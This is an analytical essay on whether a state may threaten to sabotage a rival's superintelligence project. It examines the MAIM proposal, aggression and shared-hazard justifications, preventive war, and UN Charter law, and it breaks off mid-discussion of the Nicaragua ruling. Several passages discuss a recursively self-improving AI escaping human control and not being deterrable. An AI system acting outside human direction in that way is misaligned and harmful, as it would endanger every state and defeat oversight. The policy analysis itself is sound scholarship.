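# Aggression or shared hazard: two justifications for threatening a rival's superintelligence project

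## What is being threatened, and why does it need a justification?

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some strategists hold that a state may threaten to disable a rival's attempt by covert, cyber or military means. Such a threat needs a justification because the rival has attacked no one and is working on its own soil. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Defenders of such threats argue either that the rival's project is an act of aggression or that it is a hazard to every state, including the rival.

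Suppose state A learns from its intelligence services that a company in state B is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems. People now direct the work and use AI as a tool, but from next month the AI systems will design their own successors with very little human oversight. Strategists call this fully autonomous AI research an intelligence recursion. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, all world-class and working at 100 times human speed. A's leaders fear what the company's data centre might produce within a year, so they tell B's government that A will disable it if the recursion begins.

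The scenario is hypothetical, but the companies are heading towards something like it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, distinguish a recursion from today's AI-assisted research and add that most frontier companies plan to attempt one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an early stage of the feedback loop is arguably already visible, because AI engineering now depends so much on coding agents.

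### Why this is not ordinary deterrence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. China and the United States could each damage the other's power grid, but according to Hendrycks, the threat of retaliation in kind deters both. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes the second approach, deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry more resilient so that an attacker has less to gain.

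A's threat partly resembles this, since B has not started the recursion and A wants to keep it from starting. But an attack on the power grid would be an attack on the state that made the threat, whereas in the AI case nobody has attacked anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that governments now regard AI training as normal and legitimate and would regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. They argue that MAIM can hold only if that judgement reverses, so that a large training run or data centre looks like an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless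 activity".

The activity also takes place inside B's borders and under B's laws, often at a private company. B's government may not have ordered the work and may know little about it. A is then asking B to police one of its own firms, and if B refuses, A's sabotage will damage private property and harm whoever depends on it.

A may find out late, when recursive self-improvement is already under way, and it would then want B to stop rather than refrain from starting. Strategists call this compellence, the use of a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already begun to install. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a case in which Washington risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they think a visible intelligence explosion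 could make a state willing to do the same. AI development blurs the line between deterrence and compellence because it is continuous, with the data centre running, the staff at work, and each model helping to build the next. Wildeford and Delaney give an order that a project halt as an example of what a state might try to extract by such a threat.

B may have little reason to comply. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if the rival presses on, because it might steer the rival towards less dangerous methods and would force it to spend heavily on protecting its projects. This is a fair reply, but changing how a rival builds superintelligence is a lesser aim than stopping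 it.

B's incentive to comply also depends on assurance, the promise implied in any effective threat that a target will be left alone if it complies. If B expects an attack whatever it does, it may as well carry on and harden its defences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty with notes, includes an example of assurance. It openly provides for "Protective Actions" against states that develop superintelligence, with narrowly targeted military action as a last resort, but according to its notes, any use of force should stop once the threat has clearly gone.

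If B continues and A carries out its threat, A commits a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a danger that may arise later rather than one that is about to strike. The United States considered such an attack on China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but never launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "preemption", a word that strategists usually keep for a strike against an attack about to land, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear efforts. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the same policy as threats of preventive war. Mazarr's label fits A's case better on the usual definitions, because a data centre in the first week of a recursion may be the start of something terrible but is not yet an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a rival with sole access to superintelligence is an imminent threat to other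 states' existence, so choosing either word already means taking a side on much of the dispute.

### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They say the AI superpowers are already in this position by default. Hendrycks and Khoja support that claim by arguing that frontier AI needs huge, conspicuous data centres, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Capable states can therefore watch and damage each other's projects, and they will have strong reasons to do so as superintelligence comes closer.

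"Default" here refers to vulnerabilities and incentives, not to a policy that any government had announced. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, recorded the month the paper came out, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he was not claiming Chinese officials already thought in these terms.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or advice about what they should do. A defender of the paper, commenting on their essay, granted that this could have been clearer. On the defender's reading, AI projects are vulnerable now, and the paper advises states to work to keep them vulnerable as technology changes. Predicting that states will sabotage one another requires evidence about states, but a government that threatens sabotage, and anyone who advises it to, needs to show that the threat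 would be legitimate.

The proposed responses escalate from espionage, which states do anyway, to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and then physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure around them. A state would escalate only as far as it had to, and each step would show the rival how seriously the state took the matter. Hendrycks, in the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, called physical strikes "pretty needless" when less hostile means are available. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a stable version would require clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider conflict.

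The ladder's usefulness depends on its lower rungs, cyberattack and covert sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask how vulnerable large, well-funded and perhaps state-backed AI projects will remain. If these projects become very resistant to both kinds of attack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as dangerously unstable.

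Hendrycks and his co-authors single out the recursion as the point at which a state should escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" once a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation on its own. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic whom they answer, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be quicker. A must also be able to see a rival cross the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the central difficulty, because MAIM works only if states can observe one another's progress, and reliable observation is hard. The opening scenario assumes the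 most favorable case for the threat, in which A "learns" of the company's plan.

The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system with stronger verification. Speaking to Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks left open the possibility of developing superintelligence much later, under a multilateral arrangement with clear sharing of the benefits.

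MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in reply. Hendrycks says he chose the acronym largely for the allusion, but the two differ fundamentally in timing, since the terrible response comes after an attack under MAD and before one under MAIM. Mazarr concludes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War arrangement, which rested on each side's secure ability to strike second and not on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a defect. They argue that since sabotage does not depend on retaliation, critics should not judge it by whether retaliation would be reliable.

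A short piece of game theory makes the contrast sharper. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* considers a state weighing a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of a successful strike, π the probability that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting at all. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

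πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so striking pays only if V exceeds

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

As an invented example, let I be 1 and D be 100. A strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if V exceeds about 12, but at a 10% chance V must exceed 910. Well-protected retaliatory forces push π towards zero and the threshold towards infinity, so each side can wait rather than strike.

In the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), the same paper finds no equivalent of the second strike. The follower can no longer wait safely, because a leader that keeps control of its AI dominates the follower completely, and a leader that loses control ruins them both. Complete dominance is a strong assumption of the model, but it explains why a state that felt secure behind its missiles might not feel secure while a rival used AI to build better AI.

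It also explains why the threat needs its own justification. Unlike a state retaliating for an attack it has suffered, a state that sabotages a research project can justify its action only by what the project may lead to.

### One premise with two branches

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state that builds superintelligence may endanger its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. In the plainest version of the argument, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a state that keeps control could undermine its rivals' security, while one that loses control could undermine the security of all states. Rivals therefore have a reason to threaten sabotage without first working out which outcome is more likely.

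This reasoning about incentives is concise, but as a justification it conflates two different complaints that A might have against B.

Suppose the company in B keeps control. A then fears a strategic monopoly, power so great that one state can impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The aggression argument holds that trying to gain such power is itself a hostile act, so A is defending itself when it threatens the project. Hendrycks and Khoja put this most bluntly when they say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. The argument depends on a large gap in capability between the two states. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney accepted that each side would have less reason to sabotage the other if the gap were sure to stay small, but worried that during a recursion a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference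 in capability.

The second justification, the shared-hazard argument, concerns the risk that the company loses control, so that its AI acts outside effective human direction and nobody can reliably stop it. On this view, A may threaten the project because that failure would harm everyone, whatever the builder intended. The argument does not require B to be far ahead of A or hostile to it, but it does require a serious chance that control will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that a recursion would justifiably alarm even the allies of the state that undertook it. Whether a government can rest one threat on both arguments is a harder question than the two-branch premise suggests, and each argument first needs its own defence.

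The second branch also limits whom A can usefully threaten. Deterrence works on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)* expresses doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would respond that way. A therefore has to warn B's government and the company while they can still switch the system off.

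## Is a bid for AI dominance an act of aggression?

If a research programme counts as an act of war, the state running it is the attacker and the state threatening to sabotage it is the defender, which reverses their usual roles. Hendrycks and Khoja argue for this reversal in a few paragraphs, without numbering their steps. Put in order, their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could subdue every rival, including rivals with nuclear weapons.
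2. It cannot bind itself in advance not to do so.
3. Once it has superintelligence, its rivals have no defence left.
4. A state that knowingly seeks this position therefore imposes subjection on the others.

If all four hold, a state that threatens such a project is defending itself. Strategists can use evidence to dispute the claims about power and promises. But moving from "this would leave us at your mercy" to "you are attacking us" is a moral step, and it could fail even if every claim about power were true. It also goes beyond the legal definition of aggression, which is based on the use of armed force.

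### How much power would the winner have?

Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about the speed of weapons development than about any one weapon, though they mention advanced missile defences, new kinds of drone and highly destructive cyberweapons. A state that alone had superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. Most military imbalances are "costly but bearable", in their words, but they think this one would not be bearable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

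Mazarr doubts that such a gap will open. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields well before others. In fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, so many causes interact that a far more intelligent AI may not produce much better results. Even good results take time to matter, because people have to validate discoveries or build factories. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest.

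Wildeford and Delaney have other reasons for doubting that one state would gain a decisive lead. When they wrote in 2025, AI had been advancing at a manageable pace, and China was only about six months behind the United States. A state that fell behind could also steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. And it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate, whatever happened in AI.

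A six-month lead is less reassuring if a recursion is coming. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. At the first rate, a six-month head start would be worth five years of ordinary progress, and at the second, sixty. The follower might begin its own recursion six months later and make the same progress, so the advantage could be temporary. But a temporary advantage is enough if the leader uses it to stop the follower, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, lists interfering with adversaries' AI development among the things a leader could do.

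Stealing the leader's models might not protect the follower either. Delaney notes that China may lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay said that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage itself, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

The dispute about pace therefore comes down to recursion. Mazarr grants that his picture could change if there were a single profound threshold, and a successful recursion might be one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. That is a good reason to watch and prepare for a recursion, but a weaker reason to call somebody an aggressor, because a recursion is so far only a possibility.

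Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the argument, since they would still exist after a recursion had succeeded. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that to escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would still have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one strike or build a near-perfect defence. For a disarming strike, the state would need to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden cache at the same time, and it could not rehearse the attack.

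To illustrate how demanding this is, suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13% (0.99^200), and on average two survive. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82%, but the attacker could not be sure it had reached 99.9% without testing it in a war.

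Superintelligence might improve the attacker's odds, but Fearon points out that the defender can respond even without comparable AI. It can use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs inside the attacker's country in advance. If smugglers can move huge volumes of drugs across a border, he reasons, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its rivals', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon likens conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which depends on who will run the greater risk. A state facing subjection would presumably accept very great risks.

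This is the best argument against the claim that whoever had the only superintelligence could subdue everyone else, at least where nuclear powers are concerned. But Fearon admits that he does not know what a country could do about an AI able to brainwash or extort its leaders, though he regards such powers as fanciful. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Delaney thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This estimate helps to predict what China might do, but it does not show that China's fear would be correct. If the fear were mistaken, it could at best excuse an attack, not justify it.

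### Why a promise of restraint would not settle the matter

Even if the power is real, the leader could sincerely promise to leave everyone else alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The classic explanation of this distrust comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why states fight when a bargain would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise restraint now, because nothing will hold it to the promise once it has the power to break it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know that the rising state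 may later prefer to break it.

A stripped-down model shows when this leads to war. State A is in relative decline and state B is rising. Let everything they dispute today be worth 1 to A, and let everything they will dispute later be worth F. If A fights now, it wins all of it for good with probability p, at a cost c. If A waits, B can offer it at most 1 today, and later A keeps only the share s that its remaining strength can secure. A does better by fighting if

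p(1 + F) − c > 1 + sF,

which rearranges to

(p − s)F > (1 − p) + c.

With invented values of 20 for F, 0.5 for p and 3 for c, A fights if s is below 0.325, meaning that it expects to keep less than about a third of what will be at stake. Complete subjection would make s zero, and A would then fight even with a one-in-five chance of winning, since 4 still exceeds 3.8. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war.

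However, if A's nuclear forces still protected enough to put s at 0.4, A would wait. If retaliation raised the cost of fighting to 10, A would not fight at even odds, even to escape complete subjection. An unreliable promise is therefore dangerous when combined with a very large shift in power, and Fearon says in his later chapter that AI is unlikely to produce a shift that large between nuclear states. Sabotage fits the model only loosely, because it costs less than a war and settles less, since B can rebuild.

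A negotiated limit on AI would run into the same difficulty. Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power is plausibly another. If B agrees to cap its data centres, it enters every later negotiation weaker. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's account to AI, argues that commitment problems contribute more to the risk of pre-emptive war than private information about each side's strength and resolve.

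One solution Delaney considers is for the United States to write into its AI's specification that the system must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build an AI without the same safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint, and China would need some way to check that it had. Delaney also observes that a dominant state might hold back anyway, because even a war it was almost certain to win could endanger its cities, disrupt its trade and divert resources from its own growth. That possibility offers some hope, but a rival could hardly base its defence policy on it.

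The claim that the leader cannot bind itself is well supported, but it is weaker evidence of aggression than it first appears. Fearon traces preventive war to the inability to make a binding promise, and the rising state in his account may be entirely sincere and have done nothing except grow. Because the argument applies equally to sincere and predatory states, it explains why rivals are afraid but leaves open whether anybody has wronged them.

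### What else a frightened state could do

A state that cannot trust its rival's promises may still be able to protect itself, so Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also requires that it could not do so once the rival had superintelligence. Their critics offer some support for this premise. In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr recounts their case, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck it could prevent the strike. He means this as an objection, because a state that moved fast enough could escape the threat. But if he is right, other states could no longer defend themselves by striking once a rival had superintelligence.

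Until then, Mazarr proposes that states replace MAIM's threats with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Since he does not think promises alone would overcome their distrust, the United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience. The United States would disperse and conceal its AI facilities, build in spare capacity, protect its critical infrastructure and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

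The AGI Rideout strategy, from Frelinger and Mueller, is similar in spirit. It aims to get the United States through the transition without a strategic disaster, whatever course the transition takes, and does not try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. In the model above, both proposals would raise s, the share that a state can secure after its rival has pulled ahead, so that it has less reason to fight beforehand.

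Mazarr recommends hardening AI facilities as a source of stability, but Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They say that a rival that hardens its project while dismissing demands for transparency will have confirmed its "belligerent intentions". A state that followed Mazarr's advice for purely defensive reasons could therefore look like an aggressor under MAIM. There is a case for leaving AI infrastructure deliberately vulnerable, which Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues includes among the ways a state might reassure its rivals. But a state's decision to protect its facilities is weak evidence that it plans to attack.

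Resilience is a convincing answer to the future that Mazarr expects, in which many separate dangers build up over years. It is less convincing against a recursion that multiplies the leader's research within months, because A would be preparing for weapons that nobody had yet thought of. Anyone who calls the sabotage threat the only defence still has to explain why these other proposals would fail, though the proposals do not prove that a defence would always exist.

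### Power, intent and the right to strike first

Even if B's project would leave A defenceless, it does not follow that B is attacking A. European jurists faced a similar question when one kingdom looked likely to dominate the continent. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that a neighbour's growing strength does not by itself give a state the right to attack it. He argued that a state may take up arms only if it has suffered an injury or visibly faces one, and that power threatens injury only when combined with the will to injure.

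Vattel thought that a state which had already shown itself unjust, greedy or domineering gave its neighbours grounds for suspicion. If such a state was about to gain a formidable increase in power, its neighbours could demand guarantees of good behaviour, and could use force if it hesitated to give them. He also thought the evidence required depended on the stakes, so a state whose survival was in danger did not have to wait for certainty.

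This is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They too would first demand transparency and negotiation, and would treat a refusal as grounds for going further. Vattel also requires that the rival have a record of past wrongdoing, but that may not be much of a restraint, since few great powers have a record that would satisfy their rivals.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought Vattel's test was too loose. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed a state to strike before an attack was imminent, but only against what he called a sufficient threat. The other state must show a manifest intent to injure and be preparing actively enough to make that intent a positive danger. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must also greatly magnify the risk. His leading example was Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to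 Israeli shipping and massed its army in Sinai. Walzer was writing about war, and a lesser threat might justify a cyberattack that spoils a training run, but his conditions are a reasonable test of whether anything B has done counts as aggression.

Suppose a laboratory says it is building AI to discover medicines and plans a recursion to get there sooner. It shows no intent to injure anyone, and it would need the chips, power lines and researchers it is assembling for medicine as much as for weapons. Yet if the recursion succeeded, the laboratory's government could take over the result, and A would be as exposed as if conquest had been the plan. Waiting may well magnify the risk to A, which would meet one of Walzer's three conditions. But he requires all three, so A could not treat the laboratory as an aggressor.

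Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that the stated purpose is irrelevant. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts a recursion as a "bid for dominance" because of how it could change the capability gap. This test is practical because spies can detect automated research more easily than motives. But it makes "bid" the name of an activity, so a laboratory could commit aggression without wanting to dominate anybody or even noticing that it might. If A may stop the medical project, the reason has to be the danger the project creates, and "aggression" is the wrong word for that danger.

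A state looks more threatening when its leaders say they want to win the AI race, as officials in more than one country have. But winning could mean selling the most AI, keeping a military edge or gaining power over everyone else. Walzer warned against treating political leaders' boasts as threats in themselves. He also did not count the usual preparations of an arms race as a threat unless they broke a limit the parties had formally or tacitly agreed. The rival states have agreed no such limit on recursion. So by Walzer's test, a state that talks of winning and builds data centres has not yet given its rivals cause to strike, though it may be reckless.

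The case for calling a bid for AI dominance aggression would be stronger if the government's leaders said what they meant to do with the lead. Wildeford and Delaney say one cost of MAIM is that the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. If a government adopted this aim, began an intelligence recursion and drew up plans to use the results to disarm or overthrow its rivals, it would have shown both intent and preparation. Its rivals would not have to accept its view that this was good for them.

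Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will change therefore matters more to their argument than they acknowledge. They offer it as a reason to expect that states will find sabotage easier to justify later. But if states came to agree that starting a recursion is unacceptable, a state that started one anyway would be violating a known limit, and Walzer's condition about preparation would be much easier to meet. Without such an agreement, A is enforcing a rule that B never accepted.

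A defender of the argument could object to Walzer that subjection is itself an injury, even if the dominant state never uses its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues something like this about individuals in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could interfere at any time. If the same holds between states, B wrongs A by acquiring the power to interfere, whatever B plans to do with it. This is probably the most promising support for the premise that a bid for dominance imposes subjection on others. But most states have no nuclear weapons and are already badly exposed to states that do, and few people would conclude that a small country may sabotage American or Russian weapons laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja would have to say that present imbalances are bearable and this one would not be, which depends on how much power superintelligence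 would give.

### The charge that the threat itself is coercive

In their 2025 commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr applied the charge of aggression to the threat to sabotage a rival's project, rather than to the bid for dominance, and called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They saw the pursuit of total dominance as unilateral and coercive, and the threat against it as an effort to keep some balance of power.

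Both descriptions can be true. Someone who fights off a mugger also acts unilaterally and coercively, and people do not blame him for it. The RAND phrase is accurate, but it does not show that the threat is wrong. The reply does not settle the question either, because it applies only if B is an aggressor, which is the point in dispute.

The appeal to a balance of power also needs more defence than Hendrycks and Khoja give it. Walzer objected to wars fought for the balance partly because power is always shifting, and states that fought over every shift would fight constantly and to little purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that they mean only a rival "bidding for complete power", whose success would end the balance for good. That does differ from the ordinary rise and fall of states, but it means that their moral case can be no more certain than their forecast of that outcome.

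The commentary's practical objections also bear on the justification. According to Mazarr, he and his co-authors argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

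A threat that a state could carry out only with nuclear weapons would hardly be proportionate, but Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are vulnerable to much less violent methods. They attribute the danger of miscalculation to the race for superintelligence in general. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM. It is less effective against Mazarr, who also expects fear and proposes to reduce it with a promise not to attack. He can reasonably reply that a declared right to sabotage would give both sides more to fear.

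### Where would the right to strike stop?

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research, so merely leading in AI does not count as an attack that would entitle any other state to sabotage the leader. A company with a slightly better model than its competitors is not bidding for complete power. The distinction is blurrier in practice because, as Delaney notes, the automation of research is continuous, and a leader could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. The earlier red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest would be prudent, but a wider safety margin would require A to describe more ordinary research as aggression.

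Missile defence is a difficult case for the argument. A shield that worked would take away other states' ability to retaliate and leave them at its owner's mercy, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja fear from superintelligence. They list advanced anti-missile technology first among possible superweapons. By their reasoning, a state that knowingly built such a shield would be committing an act of war.

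States have not acted as if they believed this. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia did not attack American missile defences. Fearon writes in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues that Russian concern about those defences appears to have contributed to the development of new delivery systems, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop. Russia had a countermeasure, whereas the aggression argument depends on nobody having one against superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore accept the comparison and say that a shield with no way round it would also justify a sabotage threat. That position is consistent, but an American who took it would have to grant Russia and China the right to sabotage an American shield if it ever came close to working.

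Fearon also argues that if we may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, we can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI work everywhere, immediately. Racing to build such a system first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues recommend competitiveness alongside deterrence, and Mazarr takes this to mean ensuring that others do not reach superintelligence first. The two recommendations can be compatible, since a state may want to keep up with its rivals without seeking to dominate them. But if state A threatens state B's recursion while preparing its own, B can use the same four premises to justify sabotaging A.

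## Does international law let a state attack a rival's domestic programme?

The United Nations Charter binds the United States, China and nearly every other state, even one that regards a rival's bid for AI dominance as aggression. Under the Charter, a state does not commit aggression when a company on its soil automates AI research. A rival that threatens to bomb the company's data centre probably breaks the law merely by making the threat. The law is less strict about cyber sabotage that destroys nothing, though lawyers disagree about how much less.

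### When may a state use force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. In *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), which examines possible sabotage of China's AI development, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: a state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. B is very unlikely to consent to an attack on its own data centre, and if B is the United States or China, it can veto any authorisation. A therefore has to show that it is acting in self-defence.

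Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Grimal and Pollard's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) explains that customary law, the unwritten rules states accept as binding through their practice, also lets a state act when an attack is imminent. The usual standard for imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that such an action required a need so instant and overwhelming that it left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A's leaders fear what a data centre might produce within a year, so they have time to deliberate.

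Some lawyers would give A more latitude. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is that a state may act before the last moment if its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and if it would lose the chance to defend itself by waiting. The second condition gives A its best legal argument, because Hendrycks and Khoja claim that nobody could resist a state that alone possessed superintelligence. But even if A is about to lose its last chance to stop B's project, the first condition is not met, because B has not committed itself to attacking anyone.

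Grimal and Pollard would go further. They propose that the law should let AI systems embodied in machines authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. In 2021, such a system might examine a danger that would not materialise until 2029, calculate how events would unfold, and act early if that would do less harm. They compare it to a chess engine that has worked out the endgame before the opening. They concede that the law does not generally permit this kind of pre-emption now. Even if the law were changed, the proposal would not help A much, because A lacks the complete information that a chess engine has about the board and the legal moves. A has only a partial picture of one laboratory and no experience of what a superintelligence would do.

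Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States, so they rule out self-defence as a justification for sabotage. They were writing about AI research in general and did not consider an intelligence recursion. A recursion would make the danger greater and nearer, but A would still have to point to an attack that B was going to make.

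### What counts as aggression?

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) starts from "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. It then lists examples:

- invading, occupying or annexing another state's territory
- bombarding that territory or using any weapons against it
- blockading ports or coasts
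- attacking another state's land, sea or air forces
- keeping troops in a host country beyond the terms of its agreement
- letting another state use one's territory to attack a third
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out comparable violence.

Nothing on this list resembles building a technology at home. The closest item is perhaps the one about lending territory, because it makes a state responsible for what it allows on its own soil, but it applies only if another state launches an attack from there.

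The General Assembly's list of acts of aggression is not exhaustive, and the Security Council may determine that other acts qualify. A defender of the sabotage threat could ask the Council to add intelligence recursion. But the preamble to the General Assembly's definition describes aggression as the most serious form of the illegal use of force, so adding recursion would stretch the concept a long way. The states most likely to attempt a recursion can also veto the Council's resolutions.

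The definition also counts against A because its list of acts of aggression covers bombing a data centre and using "any weapons" against another state's territory. The state that uses armed force first in breach of the Charter is presumptively the aggressor, although the Security Council may decide otherwise in light of the circumstances. No political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. If A fired a missile at the company's building, it would initially have to explain why the strike was not aggression.

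The definition guides the Security Council but does not bind states as a treaty would. However, the International Criminal Court uses the same list, and its statute covers individuals who plan or prepare an act of aggression as well as those who initiate one. The preparation must be for an act of armed force, so the provision fits officials who plan a strike on a data centre better than the engineers developing AI inside it. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court.

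### Two rulings on weapons and threats

A might reply that superintelligence is such a powerful weapon that merely acquiring it is unlawful. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, considered a weaker version of this claim in the *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It complained, among other things, that Nicaragua had built up far more military power than it needed. The Court answered that no rules limit "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

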